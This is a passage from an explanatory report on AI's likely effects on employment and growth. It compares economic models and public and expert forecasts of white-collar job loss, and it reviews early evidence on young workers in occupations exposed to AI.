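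The model doesn't follow individual careers either. Everyone in the same group earns the same wage, and a programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the start. In past episodes, displaced workers who found new jobs typically earned 10% to 20% less, and the losses were concentrated among those who changed occupation. The average wages in the table therefore leave out some of the pay that workers lose when they change occupation.

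The scenarios also leave out advanced robots, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. The 34% rise in other workers' wages in the extreme scenario depends on machines not competing with builders and electricians. Self-improving AI might design better robots sooner than the researchers assume, which would leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into.

Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model's low elasticity means that cheaper cognitive work attracts few extra buyers, but this has little effect on its results for jobs. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 in the approximate calculation for the substantial scenario reduces the necessary growth in other occupations from 7.4% to 6.1%. Cognitive employment falls mainly because the researchers assume that AI automates three-quarters of its tasks and that only one new task appears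 for every four automated. If AI mostly helped people, and new tasks appeared as fast as old ones disappeared, there would be almost no decline. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the US roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but appeared only about half as fast as automation between 1987 and 2017. The reviewers' doubt is therefore reasonable, but the more recent evidence is against it.

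More than one reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Research still depends on physical work such as laboratory experiments, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model doesn't let research improve AI itself, except through the values the researchers choose for the inputs.

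Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already showed.

### Running the public's expectations through the model

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs to the model. Korinek and colleagues then calculated what each person's answers would mean for the economy.

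Respondents predicted when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and included a small business's monthly bookkeeping. Respondents also predicted how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

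The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. About half of that use would be automation. The median estimates were that AI would save about a third of the time and that finding a new job would take about eight months, compared with three in normal times.

Among the 3,259 respondents who were asked about 2030 and answered all five questions, the median results were a GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, unemployment of 4.6% and a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment since mid-2026, all close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic gives a GDP gain of 10% on its page for general readers, probably because it combined the median answers instead of calculating each person's result and then taking the median. Anthropic says about 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

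The pollsters didn't ask anyone to predict GDP or unemployment, so these are not the public's forecasts. The answers also depended on how the pollsters asked about AI's abilities. When people in cognitive occupations were asked about a list of tasks, their median answer implied that AI could do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When they were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI could do only 27% of their working hours. That would mean AI could do about 17% of the economy's tasks, which is below even the modest scenario. People may know their own jobs better than the tasks on the list, or they may not want to imagine AI doing their work.

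### A small estimate and a very large one

Korinek and colleagues designed the modest scenario to be close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise US GDP by a total of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) derives this result from a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the economy-wide productivity gain is approximately the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on those tasks.

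The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in this calculation. It makes little difference for small changes, as in Barnett's result when remote labour grew only fivefold. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to bring moderate savings on a small share of tasks. Critics who think the estimate is too low therefore have to dispute his assumptions about AI's capability and adoption.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects AI's effect on productivity by extending recent progress. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8%. Projecting this forward gave a productivity gain of 175% after ten years. Multiplying that by the 19.9% of tasks that AI could affect and labour's 57% share of costs gives a gain of about 20% for the whole economy. But Hulten's theorem uses cost savings rather than productivity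 gains, and a 175% productivity gain cuts the labour cost of a task by 64%. Using that figure gives a gain of about 7%, which is still several times Acemoglu's estimate and assumes that people use AI for every task it could affect.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, is at the other extreme. In the model, investment in chips and research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more investment. Epoch AI says that, by default, people move to other tasks as soon as AI takes over theirs, so the model has no unemployment. Users can instead assume that nobody ever changes tasks.

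*GATE* also treats tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. If AI does 30% of tasks practically without limit, and everyone who used to do them moves to the other 70%, the remaining tasks still limit output, but there are fewer of them and more people work on each. At *GATE*'s elasticity, this raises the effective supply of labour about 2.5-fold.

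| | Barnett | Korinek and colleagues (extreme scenario) | GATE (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 or 10, between remote and in-person work | 0.5, between tasks | About 0.6, between tasks |
| Work AI does | All remote tasks, 34% of the total | Does or helps with 30% of tasks | A growing share, eventually all |
| Supply of AI labour | 100 times today's remote labour | Limited by the supply of capital | Grows with very heavy investment |
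| Displaced workers | Half move to in-person work | Move slowly, many through unemployment | Move at once |
| Output | About 1.9 or 31 times today's | 32% higher in 2030 than without AI | Grows by over 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated |

The elasticity explains most of the difference between Barnett's two results, but not the difference between *GATE* and the extreme scenario. Both have low elasticities and involve AI in about 30% of tasks, but in the extreme scenario AI reduces the cost of a task by 55% rather than to almost nothing, and workers take time to move.

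The elasticities also differ in what they measure. Korinek and colleagues apply theirs even to two instances of the same task, so in their model, accounts prepared by AI are a poor substitute for accounts prepared by a clerk. With a true drop-in worker, the two should be almost interchangeable. How far AI displaces the clerk in the model depends only on the researchers' assumptions about use and automation, and a lower price for AI doesn't by itself move more of the clerk's customers to AI.

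The value of 0.5 comes from earlier research, which traces it to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above it. These estimates are better evidence than the pandemic or people's spending on food, but they come from a period when no machine could do a whole office job.

*GATE*'s default results are hard to believe. They include global growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call far too aggressive, and they imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Real commitments were far smaller. OpenAI's Stargate data centres, for example, were promised $500 billion. When Potlogea and Ho assumed uncertain investors, lower returns to research and no movement of workers between tasks, the model still predicted 12% growth once AI had automated 40% of tasks. They conclude more cautiously that economists should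 not be confident that explosive growth is impossible, which is easier to accept than any of the model's dates.

Models with weak links can also predict very slow change. In an earlier version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti projected that automation would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with an economy in which growth did not accelerate. They based their model on past rates of automation, whereas *GATE* lets investment in AI grow as large as is worthwhile. If a drop-in worker let firms automate whole occupations at once, those past rates would be a poor guide.

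None of these models settles what would happen to wages if AI could eventually do all work, including physical work. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that growth would speed up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but wages could rise or fall. They compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with different skills raise the total wages of existing workers, though workers who do the same jobs as the immigrants may lose. Wages can fall if investors find robots so profitable that they stop buying the equipment people need for their jobs. In one of their examples, where equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if technology in that part improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

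## What do the best-known forecasts of white-collar job loss actually say?

Most of the best-known forecasts do not predict how many white-collar workers will be out of a job on a given date. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Mustafa Suleyman forecast what AI would be able to do, Citrini Research wrote a scenario, and Dario Amodei gave a four-year range of dates. None of the seven main forecasts has reached its final deadline, but three will in 2027.

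### Six questions to ask

Two people can agree that "AI will replace accounts clerks by 2030" and expect very different things. Six questions bring out the difference.

1. Does the forecast concern capability, use or employment? AI might be able to keep a firm's accounts, firms might have it do so, or fewer clerks might have jobs. Each can happen without the next.
2. Which workers does it cover? About 16.5 million Americans do all their paid work from home, while 98 million work in "cognitive" occupations.
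3. Are the losses gross or net? If AI eliminates ten clerks' posts and creates seven for people who check its work, the gross loss is ten and the net loss is three.
4. By when? A forecast for "one to five years" from now could come true next year, but nobody can show it to be wrong for five.
5. On what condition? A scenario follows from its assumptions, and its writers may not expect those assumptions to hold.
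6. With what probability? Someone who gives an event a 5% chance can honestly say that it "could" happen, and so can someone who gives it 60%.

### Three forecasts for 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast AI's capabilities. He expected AI to look like a drop-in remote worker by 2027 if computing power, algorithms and "unhobbling" kept improving as they had. He thought firms would find such a worker easy to adopt, so job losses are a natural inference, but he didn't predict how many there would be or when. He also gave no probability, though he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

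Aschenbrenner's forecast has just over a year left to run. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would rise from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, by the end of 2027. That would fit his picture of an agent that works alone for weeks, but only on software tasks and with a 50% success rate. He could be right about programmers but wrong about most other remote workers.

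In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), the "cheap remote worker" arrives in July 2027, when a fictional company called OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its best model. This version is better than OpenBrain's typical employee, and firms almost stop hiring new programmers. The scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research in the preceding months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think AGI is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2027.

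The part of the scenario set in late 2026 can already be compared with events. In it, AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones", and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The first claim is too vague to be proved wrong, because AI has surely done a little of both in a labour force of 172 million, so the claim about junior engineers is a better test of the scenario.

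Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. He was referring to the tasks of people who sit at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. He gave no conditions or probability.

His forecast could be about what AI will be able to do or about how much it will be used, but either way it doesn't predict unemployment. In the same interview he predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks, which is a claim about capability. He may come close on that, since experts already rate the best models' work on GDPval as at least as good as a professional's more than four times in five. But "will be fully automated" sounds like a claim about use, and if so, he is almost certain to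 be wrong. Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 imply that people used AI for only about 2% of the work in cognitive occupations, and much of that use helped people do the work rather than doing it for them.

### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

The most quoted forecast of white-collar job loss comes from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This is the interviewers' paraphrase, and the nearest direct quotation describes a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

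Amodei's forecast is clearly about employment. The figure for entry-level jobs seems to count jobs lost without subtracting new ones, while the unemployment rate excludes people who find other work. Amodei gave no probability, and he wanted the warning to prompt governments to act, so he presumably thought they could reduce the damage.

The predicted loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs could plausibly raise unemployment to 10% by itself, but not to 20%. At 10%, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, ten million more than in November 2026. If those ten million were half of all entry-level white-collar workers, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs to start with, or one in five cognitive jobs, which is plausible. At 20% unemployment, there would have to be about 55 million, more than half of all cognitive jobs. Unemployment would therefore reach 20% only if many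 experienced staff also lost their jobs, or if the slump spread to businesses that depend on office workers' spending.

Amodei has restated the forecast several times. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over the same period, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A disrupted job may still exist, so this could be a much weaker claim, although "will" is stronger than "could". In the essay, he also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which suggests he hadn't become more optimistic.

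In May 2026 he sounded more optimistic, and expected people to stay busy with the tenth of a job that AI left them. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. Anthropic (2026) was more cautious that month in its official *Economic Policy Framework*, writing that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor".

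These statements needn't contradict each other, because AI could do part of each job at first and the rest later. But Amodei did not say when he expected AI to take over the rest, so almost any employment figures before 2030 would fit something he has said.

The earliest date in his original range, May 2026, has passed, and the latest is May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4% in November, according to PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026), although the November rate was low partly because people had left the labour force.

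The lack of mass unemployment so far is only weak evidence against his forecast. Suppose that in May 2025 someone had given it a 50% chance, spread evenly over the period from one to five years later. By December 2026 only about an eighth of that period has passed, so the chance should fall only to about 47%. It should fall somewhat further if the losses would have built up gradually, because some would have shown by now.

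### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026, written as if it were a memo from June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak. Companies in the scenario replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI.

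Citrini called its memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and gave no probability. US share prices nevertheless fell on the next trading day, and many news reports attributed the fall partly to the memo. A vivid story about a bad outcome can lead investors to sell even if they think the outcome is unlikely, because they may not have considered it before.

The spiral in the memo is useful because Korinek and colleagues' model leaves it out. The speed of the spiral is hard to accept, however, because unemployment would have to rise by more than six percentage points in the 19 months after November 2026. During the financial crisis, unemployment took 18 months to rise by five points, from 5% in April 2008 to 10% in October 2009.

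### McKinsey and the World Economic Forum

*Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that over the next decade automation could reduce demand for US labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs. It also estimates that growth could create demand for more than 40 million, and that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to change occupation.

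The 36 million is a gross figure, equal to about 23% of current employment. Subtracting it from the 40 million leaves a net gain of at least four million jobs. Neither figure is a count of people who lose their jobs, because much of the change happens within occupations, as employers need fewer hours for some tasks and more for others. The 11 million comes closest to describing displacement, and McKinsey gives a range of six to 16 million for it, depending largely on how fast firms adopt automation.

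These figures cover all US workers and every kind of automation, including robots. But most of the shrinking occupations are in office support, sales and transport. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move to other work could do so with little or no retraining. Ramírez and colleagues call the figures model outputs under a base set of assumptions. They give no probability for the range, which shows how the result changes with those assumptions.

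The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December, estimates that employers will create 217 million jobs and eliminate 128 million by 2032, for a net gain of 89 million. The Forum based this estimate on employment data and a survey of employers' expectations, which covered more than 1,500 companies with over 24 million workers in total.

AI accounts for almost none of the net gain. The estimate includes population growth, trade, the energy transition and other trends, and the largest gains are among farm workers, builders and nurses. AI alone adds only 0.4 million jobs, the difference between about 19 million created and 18 million eliminated, according to CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026). If employers had underestimated the losses by 3%, the net effect of AI would be negative.

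The forecast also changes a good deal between editions. Allwork.Space (2024) reported an earlier projection for 2027 of 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost ones, a net loss of 14 million. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) projected a net gain of 78 million by 2030. The editions cover different periods and trends, so employers didn't necessarily become that much more hopeful, but whether any one total is a gain or a loss doesn't deserve much weight.

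The table applies the six questions to all seven forecasts.

| Forecast | Subject | Workers | Gross or net | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Capability | Remote workers | No job figure | End of 2027 | Trends continue | None |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Capability and employment | Mainly programmers | No job total | July 2027 | AI speeds up AI research | None for the scenario |
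| Amodei, May 2025 | Employment | Entry-level white-collar workers | Gross for jobs, net for unemployment | May 2026 to May 2030 | None stated | "Could" |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Capability or use | People who work at a computer | No job figure | February to August 2027 | None stated | None |
| Citrini, February 2026 | Employment | Office workers, then others | Net | June 2028 | The whole scenario | None |
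| McKinsey, September 2026 | Demand for labour | All US workers | Both | About 2035 | Base assumptions | A range without a probability |
| World Economic Forum, December 2026 | Employment | Workers worldwide | Both | 2032 | Employers' expectations hold | None |

### Which deadlines have passed

The dates set by some less prominent forecasts have already passed. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "probably in 2025" his company and others would have an AI that was effectively "a sort of mid-level engineer". By the end of that year AI was writing a large amount of code, but Zuckerberg had not said what the system had to do to count as a mid-level engineer, so his supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

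The World Economic Forum's 2020 edition projected that by 2025 a new division of labour between people and machines would eliminate 85 million jobs and create 97 million. That date has passed too, but nobody can check the forecast because no statistical agency records why a job appeared or disappeared. Unemployment and total employment are cruder measures of AI's effect, but governments publish them every month.

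The next important date is February 2027, when the shorter of Suleyman's two deadlines arrives. The same dispute is likely then, because he did not say which tasks he was counting or who would judge whether AI had automated them.

### How a scenario becomes a headline

Korinek and colleagues wrote that their three scenarios for 2030 were "not predictions" and had no probabilities attached. In these scenarios, cognitive employment falls by 0.5% to 21.5%. The newspaper The National covered the work in September 2026 in Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026), whose full headline added "in four years".

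The headline number is accurate for the extreme scenario, and the summary under the headline mentions three levels of disruption. But the study did not identify the most likely scenario, so the headline could just as accurately have used the modest scenario's figure of one in 200 white-collar jobs or the substantial scenario's figure of one in 26.

"Wipe out" also suggests dismissals, although part of the decline in the model comes from vacancies that employers leave unfilled.

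Other outlets' headlines also used the extreme scenario. The Tom's Guide headline, which begins *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, adds that the economy gets 32% richer "while workers get left behind". That is true of cognitive workers in the extreme scenario, but other workers' wages end up a third higher than they would have been without AI. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) presented the outcome as a possibility.

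A short report can include the conditions a forecast depends on. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) starts with the mildest scenario, then gives the most severe, in which nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. It then lists factors that determine which scenario happens, including how quickly firms adopt AI and whether displaced workers find other work.

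Some reports have also changed which workers a forecast covers. The summary in Ishtiaque's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (2026) gives Amodei's forecast as half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but the headline omits "entry-level". If one in five white-collar jobs is entry-level, that omission makes the predicted job loss five times as large. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, but KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) attributes to him the narrower forecast about entry-level jobs.

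The same page restates Suleyman's "most of those tasks" as nearly all white-collar work. Fortune's headline went further, giving 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated". A lawyer who uses AI to draft every contract but still appears in court would fit Suleyman's wording but not Fortune's.

Repeating a forecast can also push back its deadline. On 25 November, Puri reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level workers "within the next five years". The warning closely resembles earlier remarks to Fox News, reported in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. A reader who counted five years from the new article would expect the crisis by November 2031, a year and a half after the original deadline.

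Two outlets gave opposite impressions of the World Economic Forum's latest figures on the same day. Euronews published *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026), and Tilo published *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (2026). The "1 in 7" are the 14 workers in every 100 who employers say will need training by 2032 but are unlikely to get it. Some of them may lose their jobs, but employers did not predict that all of them would.

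### Forecasters who give probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of several hundred AI researchers, economists, industry staff and other specialists. In 2025 the panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. This could happen without anyone losing a job, since an hour that a clerk spends working with a chatbot counts as assisted.

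In a separate study, the institute asked economists what would happen to employment if AI progressed very rapidly and surpassed people at many tasks by 2030. They expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. That half comes to roughly ten million people, about as many as would lose work at the low end of Amodei's forecast, but spread over 25 years instead of five.

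Expert panels can be too cautious about AI capabilities. In 2025 the typical member of the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI had done so by November 2026. This early success is a reason to doubt the panel's sense of timing, though it doesn't prove that the 60% was wrong. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the economists' forecast, because they had already assumed rapid progress and still expected employment to change slowly.

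Forecasters often cite a question on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many users. The question is when developers will announce the first general AI system. Under its published rules, a single system has to do four things to count.

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges can use text, images and sound.
- Assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands, given the instructions.
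- Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The Metaculus date is a poor estimate of when remote workers will lose their jobs, even if Metaculus users are right about the question they answered, because none of the four tests involves a job. A perfect drop-in accounts clerk could replace every clerk in the country and still fail because it has no hands. A system could also pass all four tests but fail to retain what its manager told it last month.

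Dwarkesh Patel's forecasts are about tasks much closer to office work. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role by 2032. An AI that could learn that well would meet most of the strict definition of a drop-in worker, but not necessarily the requirement on price. In November 2026 he shortened his timeline, and he now thinks AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030. That forecast could come true even if firms had barely begun to use such AI.

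Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to happen before then as after. He also gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert.

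Patel and Erdil therefore disagree less than a reader might think from their dates. "Better than any expert" describes what AI can do, while full automation requires AI to actually do the work across the economy, so someone could consistently expect the first in 2030 and the second in 2040. They do disagree about the next few years, because Patel thinks an outcome is likely that Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of happening by a slightly earlier date.

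Full automation is also a very late point to start worrying about jobs, because half of all accounts clerks could be out of work long before AI could do everything. A median forecast of 2040 for full automation is compatible with large job losses in the early 2030s but doesn't predict them.

### Who gains from a forecast

Amodei gave his warning to Axios after spending the day on stage presenting new models that could write code. Employers who believe that AI will soon do half of junior office work have a reason to buy it early, and investors who believe this have a reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares. Amodei acknowledged that critics say he is "just hyping it up", and replied that they should ask what happens if the warnings are right.

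Even if nobody acts in bad faith, the forecast may itself cause job losses, because chief executives may cut staff in expectation of an AI that arrives late. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported AI leaders' claim that AI would soon be good enough to replace workers ("any year now!") and pointed out that chief executives were listening.

There are good replies to the charge that Amodei's warning is hype. The warning invites taxes and regulation, which most companies try to avoid. He suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models, which he said was obviously not in his economic interest. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic has also proposed expanding unemployment insurance if the unemployment rate reaches 10%.

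This shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't cancel the commercial benefit. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay $1.5 billion a year under a 3% tax. If AI replaced ten million clerks earning $50,000 each, employers would save $500 billion a year in wages, and AI companies could hope to collect much more than 3% of that. Axios' suggestion that the tax could raise trillions is doubtful. To raise $1 trillion in a year, AI companies would need revenue of about $33 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces annually.

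The other reply is that AI companies test their models before anyone outside can use them. In 2025 and 2026, people with that access had good reason to expect rapid progress, and outsiders were often surprised. Insiders' opinions therefore deserve extra weight on questions such as whether AI will be able to close a firm's accounts next year.

An AI insider's forecast deserves less weight on whether firms will dismiss their clerks than on what AI can do, because an unreleased model shows nothing about how employers will behave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economist Ben Moll argues AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. He compares them to the German industrialists who expected disaster when Russian gas stopped flowing in 2022. They knew their own factories well, but not how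 the rest of the economy would adapt.

People at Anthropic also disagree with each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder, expects the technology to improve very fast but to spread "more slowly" than most people assume. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, had seen no significant effect on the US labour market as of July 2026. Both presumably know a good deal about Anthropic's coming models, so that knowledge alone can't explain Amodei's forecast.

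Those who predict small effects have interests too. Employers who answer the World Economic Forum's survey have little reason to reveal planned job cuts, and the Forum depends on large companies for much of its income. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising workforces, so a forecast of huge but manageable upheaval suits it best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers to compare today's workers with lamplighters, who could not have imagined modern prosperity. His optimism may be sincere, but it also makes his products easier to sell to people who fear for their jobs.

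Academic economists have less money at stake, but they have built their careers on models of past automation and may be slow to accept that AI doesn't fit those models. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training their models. He therefore has a financial interest in customers believing both that AI will eventually do most jobs and that it still has a lot to learn.

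The six questions also apply to sceptical forecasts. According to The News, The Economist has argued that AI is more likely to reshape white-collar jobs than to make them redundant. That forecast includes no date or number of jobs, so it is as hard to test as one that says AI "could wipe out" jobs. McCrory was more precise, predicting in July 2026 that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. He gave no probability, and economists may disagree about what caused any increase, but he will have been right if unemployment is still near 4% in July 2027.

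## Have white-collar jobs been lost to AI so far?

By late 2026 AI had not visibly reduced total white-collar employment in the United States. Young people were finding fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the reason. Clients of online freelancers cut back on writing and coding work within months of ChatGPT's release, which is the clearest evidence of displacement so far.

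### The totals

US payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and unemployment was 4.0%, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). The bureau called employment "essentially unchanged" because the margin of error on the monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs. Revisions took 78,000 jobs off the figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

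U.S. job growth averaged only 47,000 a month over the last three months. A few years ago that would have raised unemployment, but the economist Dean Baker says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that it is now enough to hold the rate steady because net immigration is close to zero. Weak job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing workers.

Other November figures looked worse than they were. The labour force grew by 337,000 in a year, after adjusting for a change in population estimates. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that it had shrunk by a million, which might suggest that displaced workers were giving up looking for work. But Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, points out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted the new estimates in January without revising earlier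 months. The share of unemployed people who had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks rose to 28%, the highest since 2021, mainly because fewer people were newly unemployed.

National unemployment can hold steady even when one occupation loses many jobs. The country's 1.6 million accounts clerks make up about 1% of all workers. If AI put a tenth of them out of work and none found another job, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

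Industry figures are little more help in finding an effect of AI. Financial firms, which employ many workers exposed to AI, cut 5,000 jobs in November, but shops and warehouses cut more. Researchers therefore have to compare occupations instead.

### How researchers look for an effect

Suppose that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment falls by 4% in occupations highly exposed to AI and rises by 6% in the others. The standard method attributes the difference of ten percentage points to AI. It assumes that without AI both groups would have grown at the same rate.

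That assumption is doubtful for 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and were starting to correct this. A change in US tax law also stopped firms from immediately deducting software development costs. All of this could have reduced the hiring of programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI.

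Immigration can distort the comparison in either direction. Many recent immigrants work in construction, farming and restaurants, where exposure to AI is low. The large inflow of 2022 to 2024 raised employment in those jobs and made office work look worse by comparison. The drop in immigration since then has had the opposite effect and could be hiding some job losses caused by AI.

The method can also count the same person twice. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, employment falls by one in the exposed group and rises by one in the comparison group, so the gap widens by two people although nobody is out of work.

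Researchers also have to choose a measure of exposure. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared five measures and found correlations between them of about 0.55 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The measures differed more for highly exposed occupations than for the rest, so an occupation that is classed as exposed in one study may be in the comparison group in another.

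### Young workers

The most discussed evidence of job losses comes from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

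Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a base of 100). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

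The 19% gap is large for the workers affected but small for the economy, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. Closing the gap completely would raise total employment at these firms by about 1% at most.

The shortfall came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations, like everyone else, became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while young people's employment held up where people mostly use it for help with their own work. This pattern is the best reason to suspect that AI contributed, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

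Several economists have proposed explanations other than AI. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argued that interest rates could account for the change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. In the August revision of the main study, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. But the adjustment is imperfect because the sensitivity figures come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods.

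Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The ADP records show something similar. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by 30 points from mid-2020 onwards. ChatGPT can't have caused the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by November 2022 and only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal doesn't explain them.

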